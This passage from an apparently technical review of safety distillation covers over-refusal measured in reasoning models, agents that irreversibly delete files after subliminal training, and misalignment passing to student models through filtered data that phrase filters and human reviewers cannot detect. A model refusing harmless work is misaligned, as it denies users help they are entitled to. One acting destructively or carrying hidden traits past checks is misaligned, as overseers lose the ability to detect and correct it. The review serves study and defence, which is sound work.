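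### Simple checks

The easiest check is to search the training answers for phrases such as "the policy", "the instructions above", "the text" and "the example" before training begins. A person should read a sample of the matches because some will be legitimate, such as a mention of "the policy" in an answer about home insurance. Searching answers that the teacher wrote without the safety prompt gives a baseline. Unusual labels from the prompt, such as headings or the names of risk categories, are especially good search terms because they rarely appear by chance.

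In on-policy self-distillation the teacher writes no answers to search, so the developer has to search the student's own answers at intervals, as Tian and colleagues did for "hint". It helps to start early. In their counts, the smaller student's rate after the first pass was only slightly above that of the student whose teacher had no hint, and two passes later it was about fifty times as high.

Checking whether a reference is false takes more than a word search. A developer can ask the student to quote the rule it has just cited and compare the quotation with the safety prompt. A close match suggests that the student learned the rule. If the quotation matches another company's policy or a prompt from an earlier stage of training, the reference is probably left over from that source. If it matches nothing and changes each time the developer asks, the student probably made the rule up.

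Asking a student to quote its safety prompt can mislead a developer in two ways. Context distillation trains the student to act on a policy rather than recite it, so the student may follow a rule faithfully but quote it badly. It may also make up a convincing quotation when asked. Laguna and colleagues found that models with cartridges often answered as though the document contained evidence that it did not. A developer can test for this by asking the student to quote a rule that the safety prompt does not contain, such as one about gardening. If the student supplies one, the developer has little reason to trust its other quotations.

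Even an accurate quotation doesn't prove that the rule caused the decision. When the stakes justify the effort, the developer can test this by changing one thing at a time, as in the test with the self-preservation prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. If the rule was trained into the weights, the developer can compare the student with a neutral-prompt control or train another student without that rule in the teacher's prompt.

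## Unneeded safety deliberation in reasoning traces

If the teacher is a reasoning model, the safety prompt changes its trace as well as its answer. Before explaining that mixing bleach and ammonia releases toxic fumes, the teacher may compare the question with the policy, consider whether the user wants to make the gas, and decide that the policy allows a warning. This reasoning is useful for that question, but a student that learns to write it before every answer will also check whether a sponge cake recipe is dangerous, which uses extra time and tokens and may cause refusals.

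### From a policy to a training trace

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the usual deliberative alignment pipeline. A developer labels each request by risk type and gives it to a reasoning model along with the policy for that type. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The developer then discards the policy, removes examples that a reward model rates as unsafe, and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. Reinforcement learning often follows.

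With $x$ for the request, $r$ for the trace and $y$ for the final answer, the student learns to maximize

$$\log p_S(r, y \mid x) = \log p_S(r \mid x) + \log p_S(y \mid x, r).$$

Both terms on the right are sums over tokens, so if the trace has 500 tokens and the answer has 100, the trace supplies five-sixths of the tokens the student trains on. Most of the training therefore teaches the student to imitate the teacher's reasoning habits, though users may never see them.

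The guidelines in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin et al., 2025) mostly cover how to reason rather than what to refuse. In the basic version, the teacher is told to split its reasoning into steps, starting with a budget of six, and to analyze boldly because the user cannot see its thoughts. Longer versions add a safety score between 0 and 1 after each reflection, and one also lists ten considerations, including cultural sensitivity and legal compliance.

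The researchers put the guidelines before each harmful request and usually had GPT-4o answer. They kept an answer only if one model judged that its trace followed the guidelines and another judged that the answer was a refusal. They then deleted the guidelines and fine-tuned students on the traces and answers, along with examples of helpful requests. In one training example, about shoplifting, the trace includes a check of its own steps, with the lowest safety score so far (0.9) and the rules for each range of scores. A student could repeat this check on a question about train times, which doesn't need one.

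An 8-billion-parameter student trained with guidelines on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful requests gave unsafe answers to 4% of a set of well-known jailbreaks, compared with 45.5% for a student trained on plain refusals. It answered 92% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 95% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When trained on a much smaller set, the guideline-trained student scored lower than the refusal-trained student on tool use (43.6% against 54.4%) but much higher on school mathematics (66.9% against 8.3%). With the larger set, it scored higher on both. These scores don't measure how much safety reasoning the student writes on an ordinary request.

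Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the 1,000 examples in *STAR-1* from harmful requests alone. They wrote eight policies and had DeepSeek-R1 answer about 41,000 requests, each with the relevant policy in its context. GPT-4o then rated every example for safety, relevance of the rules applied, and soundness of reasoning. From the 2,368 examples that got full marks on all three, the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000. Filtering for relevance can remove traces that apply the wrong rule, but the student can't learn from these examples when to skip the safety check, because every request calls for one.

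SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples, also has traces from DeepSeek-R1, but these traces do not cite policies. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model answered 93.3% of harmful requests safely after training on STAR-1, compared with 70.6% after training on SafeChain. Strict filtering explains part of the gap, since the same model reached only 83.9% after training on lower-rated STAR-1 examples.

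### Opening every trace with a safety check

A student trained only on such examples gets no traces that go straight to the task. Any tendency to skip the safety check for a request like a cake recipe has to come from its earlier training.

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately train a model to begin its reasoning traces with a safety check. They give the model a system prompt about safe reasoning, have it write an opening paragraph on the risks of each request, and then let it continue the trace. Training on these traces makes the opening part of the model's normal format. The training requests include harmless ones, because a model that checked only requests that looked dangerous could miss a well-disguised jailbreak. Reinforcement learning then rewards checks whose detail suits the request and discourages excessive ones.

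A simpler intervention shows more clearly how such an opening affects responses to harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested a version of SafePath that adds a short safety reminder to the start of every trace, without training the model, on 2,885 harmless requests and 2,500 harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, normal trace (%) | Harmless requests refused, safety opening (%) | Harmful requests answered, normal trace (%) | Harmful requests answered, safety opening (%) |
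|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 13.5 | 86.9 | 68.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 21.2 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 30.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 38.5 | 71.9 | 47.3 | 31.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.9 | 48.8 | 26.5 | 22.5 |

The opening made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Many of those requests were evidently borderline, since gpt-oss-20b refused 45% of them even without the reminder, so the increase would probably be smaller on clearly harmless requests. Still, an unneeded safety check not only wastes tokens but can also make a refusal more likely, because the model continues from what is already in its trace.

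### Traces written by the student's own model

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to the safety-prompt case and limits where the prompt can have an effect. A frozen copy of the student answers harmful requests after an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It answers harmless requests without that instruction. A safety classifier removes unsafe answers, and the student trains on the remaining traces and answers with the instruction deleted.

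On harmless requests, the training target is simply the model's own distribution with the unsafe answers taken out. By the reasoning of the theorem in *Denser ≠ Better*, no other safe target is closer to the original model. On harmful requests, the instruction also changes the proportions of the safe answers. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which it multiplies the probability of a safe answer $y$. Let $V$ be the variance of $w$ divided by the square of its mean, both taken over the original model's safe answers. Lee and colleagues prove that the extra divergence this causes, $H$, has a limit:

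$$H \le \mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmful}}\,\ln(1+V).$$

Suppose a model originally answers a harmful request with a refusal 10% of the time, a useful warning 10% of the time and a recipe otherwise. With the instruction, it refuses 60% of the time and warns 20% of the time. The instruction multiplies the probability of a refusal by 6 and of a warning by 2, so $V$ is 0.25 and the limit is 0.223 nats. The actual extra divergence is 0.131 nats. The classifier removes the recipes, but refusals have risen from half to three-quarters of the safe answers, and the student learns that change too.

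The researchers compared ThinkSafe with training on other data. The table shows results for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models they used. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three benchmarks, and the reasoning scores are averages over four.

| Training data | 0.6B, harmful answers (%) | 0.6B, XSTest refusals (%) | 0.6B, reasoning (%) | 8B, harmful answers (%) | 8B, XSTest refusals (%) | 8B, reasoning (%) |
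|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 40.6 | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

DirectRefusal attaches the same fixed trace to every refusal, so the student has no example of weighing a request. The student refuses 83.6% of harmless requests for this reason, not because it deliberates too much. Kim and Kim found a similar result with a stock refusal sentence.

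Removing the traces from ThinkSafe's refusals also did harm. In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the average of the harmful-answer and XSTest refusal rates rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and the reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. In the smallest Qwen3 model, that average improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but the reasoning score still fell by two points. Some deliberation in the safety data seems to protect reasoning, perhaps because the student doesn't have to switch between thinking and not thinking.

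The source of the traces matters more for small models. In the table, SafeChain and STAR-1 lower the smallest model's reasoning score by three to five points, while ThinkSafe lowers it by one. At 8 billion parameters, all the methods raise the score. Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, on each other's safety traces. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, so matching the teacher's size to the student's is not enough to preserve reasoning.

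Pathmanathan and Huang found an even larger loss when a strong student learned from a weak teacher. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost 48% to 57% of its general ability, measured on mathematics and knowledge questions, after training on safety traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger teachers caused smaller losses, which suggests that the quality of the weak teacher's reasoning contributed more to the loss than the policies did.

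ThinkSafe's low refusal rates depend on the test. Lee and colleagues measured a rate of 1.2% on XSTest, but on the broader set of harmless requests used by Ri and colleagues, ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%, and STAR-1 raised it to 45.5%. Ri and colleagues used different graders as well as different requests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is another reason not to rely on XSTest alone.

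### Where the decision to refuse forms

If the check at the start of a trace settles the outcome, the rest of the deliberation may not affect it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests this by cutting a trace after each sentence and letting the model finish it ten times from each cut. The main comparison uses 32 prompts per model, each chosen because different traces for it led to opposite outcomes.

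DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, often settled on refusing or complying after one sentence of its reasoning trace. It refused in all 15 continuations when the trace began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but almost always complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". Another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded similarly to these openings and may have inherited the association from the shared teacher. In contrast, gpt-oss-20b settled on an outcome more gradually over the trace.

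The researchers suggest that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the two models differ in size and nobody has documented any safety-specific training for the DeepSeek students. Distillation alone also cannot explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b began its safety training by imitating traces that reason about policies and only then went through reinforcement learning.

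Students sometimes write a sound assessment and then ignore it. In an experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues, a student that had learned to score its own reasoning gave a step 0.0 for safety, called the content extremely harmful, and then produced it. After the researchers added a final stage to the guidelines that required the teacher to base its answer on the lowest score, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against the student fell from 11.0% to 4.5%. So a student can also learn, at least in part, to base its answers on its assessments if its training traces connect the two.

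Pathmanathan and Huang found a similar disconnect in their student models, whose unsafe answers still tended to follow traces that looked like reasoning. Many requests that got an unsafe answer on one attempt got a safe one in more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before safety training, which suggests that the old behavior remained despite the new style of trace.

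To test whether models decide to refuse before they start reasoning, Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from a model's internal activations at the first token of the trace. Across four models, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen refused request above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted refusals much less well, so the signal was in the activations, not the wording. Once the first fifth of a trace was fixed, different continuations mostly led to the same outcome, including in gpt-oss-20b.

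The two studies used different requests, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the gradual pattern in the other study. Ri and colleagues averaged over many harmful and harmless requests, most of which may be easy for a model, while the other study selected requests on which the trace changed the outcome. An early prediction also doesn't prove that the trace has no effect, because the first fifth can contain several sentences, including the opening that was so important for the DeepSeek student.

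A more direct way to test whether deliberation serves a function or only looks like deliberation is to count how often a trace changes direction, for instance from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward help, and check whether the change affects the answer. Ri and colleagues did both, measuring the effect by generating 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it.

| Model | Changes of direction per trace | Changes that affected the answer, per trace | Share that affected the answer (%) |
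|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Qwen3-8B, which learned its reasoning through distillation, went back and forth almost four times as often as gpt-oss-20b but made about the same number of changes that mattered. This fits the suggestion that distilled models learn the form of deliberation without its function, though the two models differ in many other ways.

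The effects of further safety training fit less well with the idea that imitation mainly copies the appearance of deliberation. If it did, training on another model's traces should add changes that don't affect the answer. Instead, such training, as with STAR-1, reduced the total number of changes but largely preserved those that affected the answer. Training on a model's own traces, as with ThinkSafe, reduced both the changes that affected the answer and those that didn't. Distillation can evidently produce deliberation that has little effect, but it doesn't have to, and a developer cannot tell from the text of a trace which kind a student has learned.

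### Plain requests and borderline ones

Researchers usually measure a student's refusals and accuracy, but they seldom measure how much of its reasoning trace on a harmless request concerns safety. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting these tokens in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, though they used reinforcement learning, not distillation. They trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents could write a separately marked safety check before an action or skip it, so the tokens in each check were easy to count.

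After training, safety checks made up about 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens, and its turns became longer. Phi-4, which had been overly cautious, used 20% to 24% fewer tokens per turn and refused 56% fewer harmless tasks. Learning when to check may have reduced its token use, but so may the reward's penalty on long turns. Still, the results show that explicit safety reasoning does not necessarily make a model slower or more cautious.

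Asking for checks in a prompt had a clearer downside. Without training the models, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 instructions for the same optional check and a tool for refusing. Refusals of harmless tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark rose from zero to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5. The tool may account for part of the increase, since it gave the models an explicit way to refuse. A developer who distilled these models' behavior would need to filter out the unnecessary refusals and the checks that lengthened the output without leading to a refusal.

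A model may have good reason to check every request, because a disguised jailbreak can look like a plain request until the model examines it. Wei and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which a prompt mixes one harmful idea with $k$ harmless ones, and prove that the number of safety steps needed to refuse it grows at least in proportion to $k$. In their tests of Qwen3-1.7B on the most complex jailbreaks, safety reasoning made up 24.8% of the trace when the model refused and 6.4% when the attack succeeded. This correlation doesn't show that safety reasoning caused the refusals, because a model that is about to refuse naturally writes more about safety.

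The case against safety deliberation is strongest for unambiguous requests. A model gains nothing by considering privacy law before multiplying two numbers, and the safety-opening experiment suggests that looking for danger can cause refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) therefore aims to train models to reason about safety request by request. The researchers warn that rewarding safety alone can teach a model to refuse anything ambiguous, and that training on these refusals may weaken its reasoning, since refusing everything requires no particular thought.

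Longer deliberation can help most on borderline requests, but the training data must include cases where the model deliberates and then helps. The 915 harmless examples that reduced over-refusal in the Qwen3 models came from Wang, Tu and colleagues, who rewrote STAR-1's harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about and answer them. In their tests on two other models, the examples again reduced both over-refusal and safety. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the reasoning score rose slightly. The added examples show the student that it should think about a request with a dangerous-sounding word before deciding whether to refuse.

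Checking plain requests for safety is probably acceptable if it helps the model catch disguised attacks, stays brief, and does not change the answer. A developer can measure how much a student deliberates about safety by having a judge model mark the sentences about safety in its traces on ordinary questions, then comparing the total with that of a neutral-prompt control. Removing unneeded checks from the training data is safer than penalizing the student for writing them, as is also true of references to a missing policy.

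## Evidence that traits pass through data that do not show them

Every side effect described so far leaves something in the training data that a developer can search for, such as a refusal, a disclaimer, a mention of "the policy" or a needless safety check. Deleting all of these traces may not be enough, because a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the best-known demonstration, a student model developed a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers generated by a teacher with that preference.

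### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, introduced the effect, and Nature published their work in April 2026. The main experiment had five steps:

1. Give a GPT-4.1 model a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. Have this teacher continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that breaks a strict format, so that only numbers remain.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
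5. Ask the student about its favorite animal, in many different wordings.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher had a neutral prompt and no favorite. The difference therefore comes from the teacher's prompt and not from training on numbers as such.

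Harmful traits passed the same way. Students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Preferences also passed through computer code. In a more realistic test, a teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment, checks similar to those developers often apply before distillation. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

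Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either with prompted classifiers or by reading many examples themselves. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that related references may have remained in the data despite the filters. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to traits better than chance.

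### The shared base model

Subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Training on numbers written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore gives the condition as the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. A theorem about small training steps supports this condition.

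Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that a skill also passed to a student with the teacher's base model but not to one with a different base. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and trained students on those answers. The student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at letter counting. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

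*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes traits passing between different models when the teacher writes prose answers to open-ended questions instead of listing numbers. Prose can carry cues that any model can interpret, such as tone or choice of topic, so some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from evidence too weak for a person to notice.

Context distillation of a model into itself fully meets the condition that teacher and student start from the same model. The owl experiment is also a case of context distillation, because its teacher is prompted. PolicyAlign, ThinkSafe and Meta's work on Llama 2 all use the same model as teacher and student. STAR-1 does not when the student is a Qwen model, because its traces come from DeepSeek-R1.

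An owl prompt has nothing to do with numbers, whereas a safety prompt openly changes answers about poisonous gas. A safety-distilled student therefore learns from visible refusals and warnings in addition to anything it learns subliminally, and the two effects are hard to separate.

A shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), researchers have seen a trait disappear when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer to training with LoRA.

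The amount of training data can also affect whether a student picks up a teacher's trait. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on between 1,000 and 40,000 unrelated examples from teachers that each favored one of 16 animals. The student's preference for the teacher's animal increased more than its preference for any other in 2 of the 16 cases with the smallest set and in 14 with the largest. Repeating a small set did not have the same effect as adding new examples. A developer who tests a student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

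### What the student picks up

The student does not always acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. With little data, Dong and colleagues found that a teacher that favored tigers could produce a student that favored lions. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied such cases systematically, using 30 traits in each of several categories, such as colors and cities. For a teacher with trait $z$, they measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each possible answer $z'$:

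$$\text{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}.$$

The average is over questions $q$ such as "What's your favorite color?" A teacher told to prefer emerald, for example, raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

The teacher's own trait gained more than any of the other 29 candidates in 24.7% of 900 comparisons, against about 3% expected by chance. Transfer was also stronger between related traits, such as two shades of green, than between unrelated ones in all 30 experimental conditions. If traits from safety prompts transfer similarly, a test for one exact trait, such as advising users to see a doctor, could miss a student that had become more cautious in a related way.

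A student may also pick up the subject of its teacher's prompt without picking up the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) prompted teachers to love or hate something, had them write 100,000 number sequences, and trained students on the numbers. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat 8% of the time. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so 42% of the time, and students of a cat-hating teacher 39%. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the color crimson. Students named it as their favorite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

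That study mainly tested whether a trait learned from text affects how a model represents images. The students were versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both text and images as input. After training only on numbers, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of their teacher's trait. For animals and colors, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between the trait's pictures and other pictures in its category.

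Amjith and colleagues then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator, Qwen-Image. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. The increases for colors, patterns and art styles were at most 0.8 points, although the students had learned these traits too. Testing only one kind of output can therefore miss a trait that appears in another.

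Conditional behavior can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number sequences. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with such names and never for other prompts. Both the condition and the response transferred, which matters because a safety policy is also a conditional rule. These students were trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on sampled numbers instead required 50 times as many sequences and produced a weaker effect.

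### Traits in a judge's scores

A student can inherit a trait without training on anything its teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had small models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge built from the same model as the student scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. A system prompt or fine-tuning had given the judge a preference for a particular animal. The student received no text from the judge and learned only from the relative scores of its own lists.

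Kim and Choi trained students in pairs whose judges favored different animals, so that they could subtract the changes common to both students. They tested 46 combinations of student, kind of judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and found clear transfer in 17. The transfer disappeared when they removed the part of the score on which the two judges differed. Judges built from another model family, or from larger models, produced no detectable transfer in any single combination, so sharing a base model matters here too.

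The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers sampled students' answers in twelve combinations, and the animals named shifted in only two of them, which could be chance.

Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, which are closer in manner to what a safety prompt might encourage. Transfer appeared at some stage of training in 7 of 12 combinations, but by the end two students had moved away from their judge's preference. The largest changes in the students' implied choices were about one percentage point. On-policy self-distillation scores every token instead of whole answers, so it gives the student much more information about the teacher.

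### How close this comes to a safety prompt

Most of these traits are simple preferences, which Cloud and colleagues call a limitation of their study. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment testing whether over-refusal or hedging passes from a safety-prompted teacher through answers that show neither.

The closest test is Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios to make one more willing to accept harm to people and the other more eager to avoid it. Both copies and the original then answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers, and the data contained no refusals or harmful requests. They trained students with different base models on these answers and tested them on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.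 In a second experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them.

| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher, harm avoided (%) | Original teacher, harm avoided (%) | Harm-avoiding teacher, harm avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the teacher's answers | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on the teacher's answers | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
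| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the teacher's scores | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on the teacher's scores | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

Caution passed from teachers to students through ordinary correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, students of the harm-avoiding teacher and students of the original teacher differed by 13 points, more than twice the difference between the teachers. The more cautious students also became less willing to act when only property was at risk, which resembles over-refusal. When the teachers only gave scores, however, willingness to accept harm passed to students much more clearly than caution did.

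Other results make this weaker evidence about refusals. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the students' behavior did not consistently follow their teachers', and Tang and Yen did not measure refusals of harmless requests. Students of a second family of teachers, based on a Mistral model, showed weaker effects, and one student showed almost none. The teachers were fine-tuned rather than prompted.

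König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse, the reverse of what a safety prompt is meant to do, and trained students of the same model only on its answers to harmless requests. The students then complied with more harmful requests than control students did. The test used only 100 requests and did not check whether disturbing the teacher in an unrelated way would have had the same effect. Dong and colleagues gave their teacher an "evil" system prompt, which is closer in form to a safety prompt. After training on 40,000 unrelated examples, its students gave unsafe answers 33.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a control.

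These studies make it plausible that a student model can pick up some general caution from a safety-prompted teacher, even when the teacher's answers look normal. They don't show how much, and the 60% from the owl experiment shouldn't be applied to disclaimers or refusals. Many models already refuse and hedge, so a small inherited increase in caution could have no visible effect, or it could make the student refuse borderline requests it would otherwise answer.

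### Why filtering phrases cannot rule it out

Suppose a developer distills the bleach policy and deletes every answer that contains a refusal, a disclaimer or the word "policy". Write $F$ for the set of answers that pass this filter, $p_T$ for the teacher with the safety prompt and $p_0$ for the same model without it. Among the answers that pass, the two differ by

$$\frac{p_T(y\mid y\in F)}{p_0(y\mid y\in F)} = \frac{p_0(F)}{p_T(F)}\cdot\frac{p_T(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

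The first factor on the right is the same for every answer, so filtering does not change the relative odds of the remaining answers. If the prompt doubled the odds of an answer that says "handle" over one that says "approach", they are still doubled after filtering. The student trains on thousands of such differences, and if it shares the teacher's base model, it may respond to them as the prompted teacher would.

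A trait can pass to a student model even when no single training example looks suspicious. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to write first. This destroyed the original sequences and kept only the overall frequency of those numbers. The new data still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, depending on the trait and model. A reviewer who inspects examples one at a time is unlikely to find such a signal.

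Traits can also pass through text whose meaning does not show them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, used a teacher model with a preference for one animal to paraphrase ordinary text faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference passed even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. When Tang and Yen had a different model rewrite their teachers' answers, the difference between the cautious and harm-accepting students remained.

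Filtering can even add a signal. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts too readily, then had it carry out safe tasks. They discarded any record that matched a list of 25 word patterns, such as "remove", "clean" and "trash". In a later test where the students' actions took effect, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. But the filter had removed much of the biased teacher's work, keeping between 64 and 245 of 400 records in three runs, while keeping nearly all of the controls' records. These removals created a pattern across the dataset that no check of individual records would find.

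*Mechanist* (2026) reports a similar result with images. Researchers removed every banana from the images made by a teacher that preferred bananas, and apples made up 50.3% of what was left. The student still generated bananas substantially more often than a student trained on a regular teacher's images.

A developer can instead stop the teacher from writing certain words or symbols. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this with prompted teachers. When they banned digits, a teacher prompted to love snails wrote "Snail" over and over instead of numbers. When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai". In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, banning the character the teacher overused most led it to overuse another. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral prompts.

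The bans still helped. The widest one cut measured transfer to a quarter of its earlier value when a raven teacher and its student were compared with a snail teacher and its student, although the two teachers' character frequencies still differed 81% as much as before. So a large remaining difference in the data need not have a large effect on the student, and removing visible phrases may help more than the formula suggests. But passing a phrase filter is not evidence that an answer is free of the safety prompt's influence. Having the teacher write the answer without the prompt, as ThinkSafe does for harmless requests, is a surer way to avoid that influence.

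## How hidden traits are transmitted and when they are not

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how a list of numbers can pass a liking for owls from a teacher model to a student. These explanations lead to different expectations about which parts of an unseen safety prompt a student could pick up, and under what kind of training.

### A small step toward the teacher

The most general explanation is a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever inputs the developer chose.

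A short calculation shows why. Suppose that teacher and student started from the same weights and that the teacher has since moved a small distance $\delta$ away from them. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on a given input changes when each weight changes. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

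$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A positive product means the step points partly in the direction the teacher moved. The sign doesn't depend on the input, so this holds for numbers as well as for questions about owls. The product is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for that input. A loss based on KL divergence gives the same sign.

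The calculation assumes a shared starting point, a teacher that has not moved far from it, and a single small step of plain gradient descent, and it does not determine the size of the effect. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, its number output is $3a+b$, and its liking for owls is $b$. The teacher raises $b$ by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.1. A student that learns to match that output by gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.03 and $b$ by 0.01. It matches the teacher's numbers exactly, but its liking for owls rises only a tenth as much as the teacher's. A behavior that depended on $b-a$ would rise by 0.1 in the teacher and fall by 0.02 in the student.

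Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognize digits without training on any images of digits or on any of the outputs used to classify them. The theorem applies less directly to prompted language-model teachers. A prompt does not change the weights, so $\delta$ is zero for both the owl-loving teacher and a safety-prompted copy of the student. Extending the theorem to these cases requires showing that a prompt affects the model much as a small change to its weights would.

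### Which tokens carry the trait

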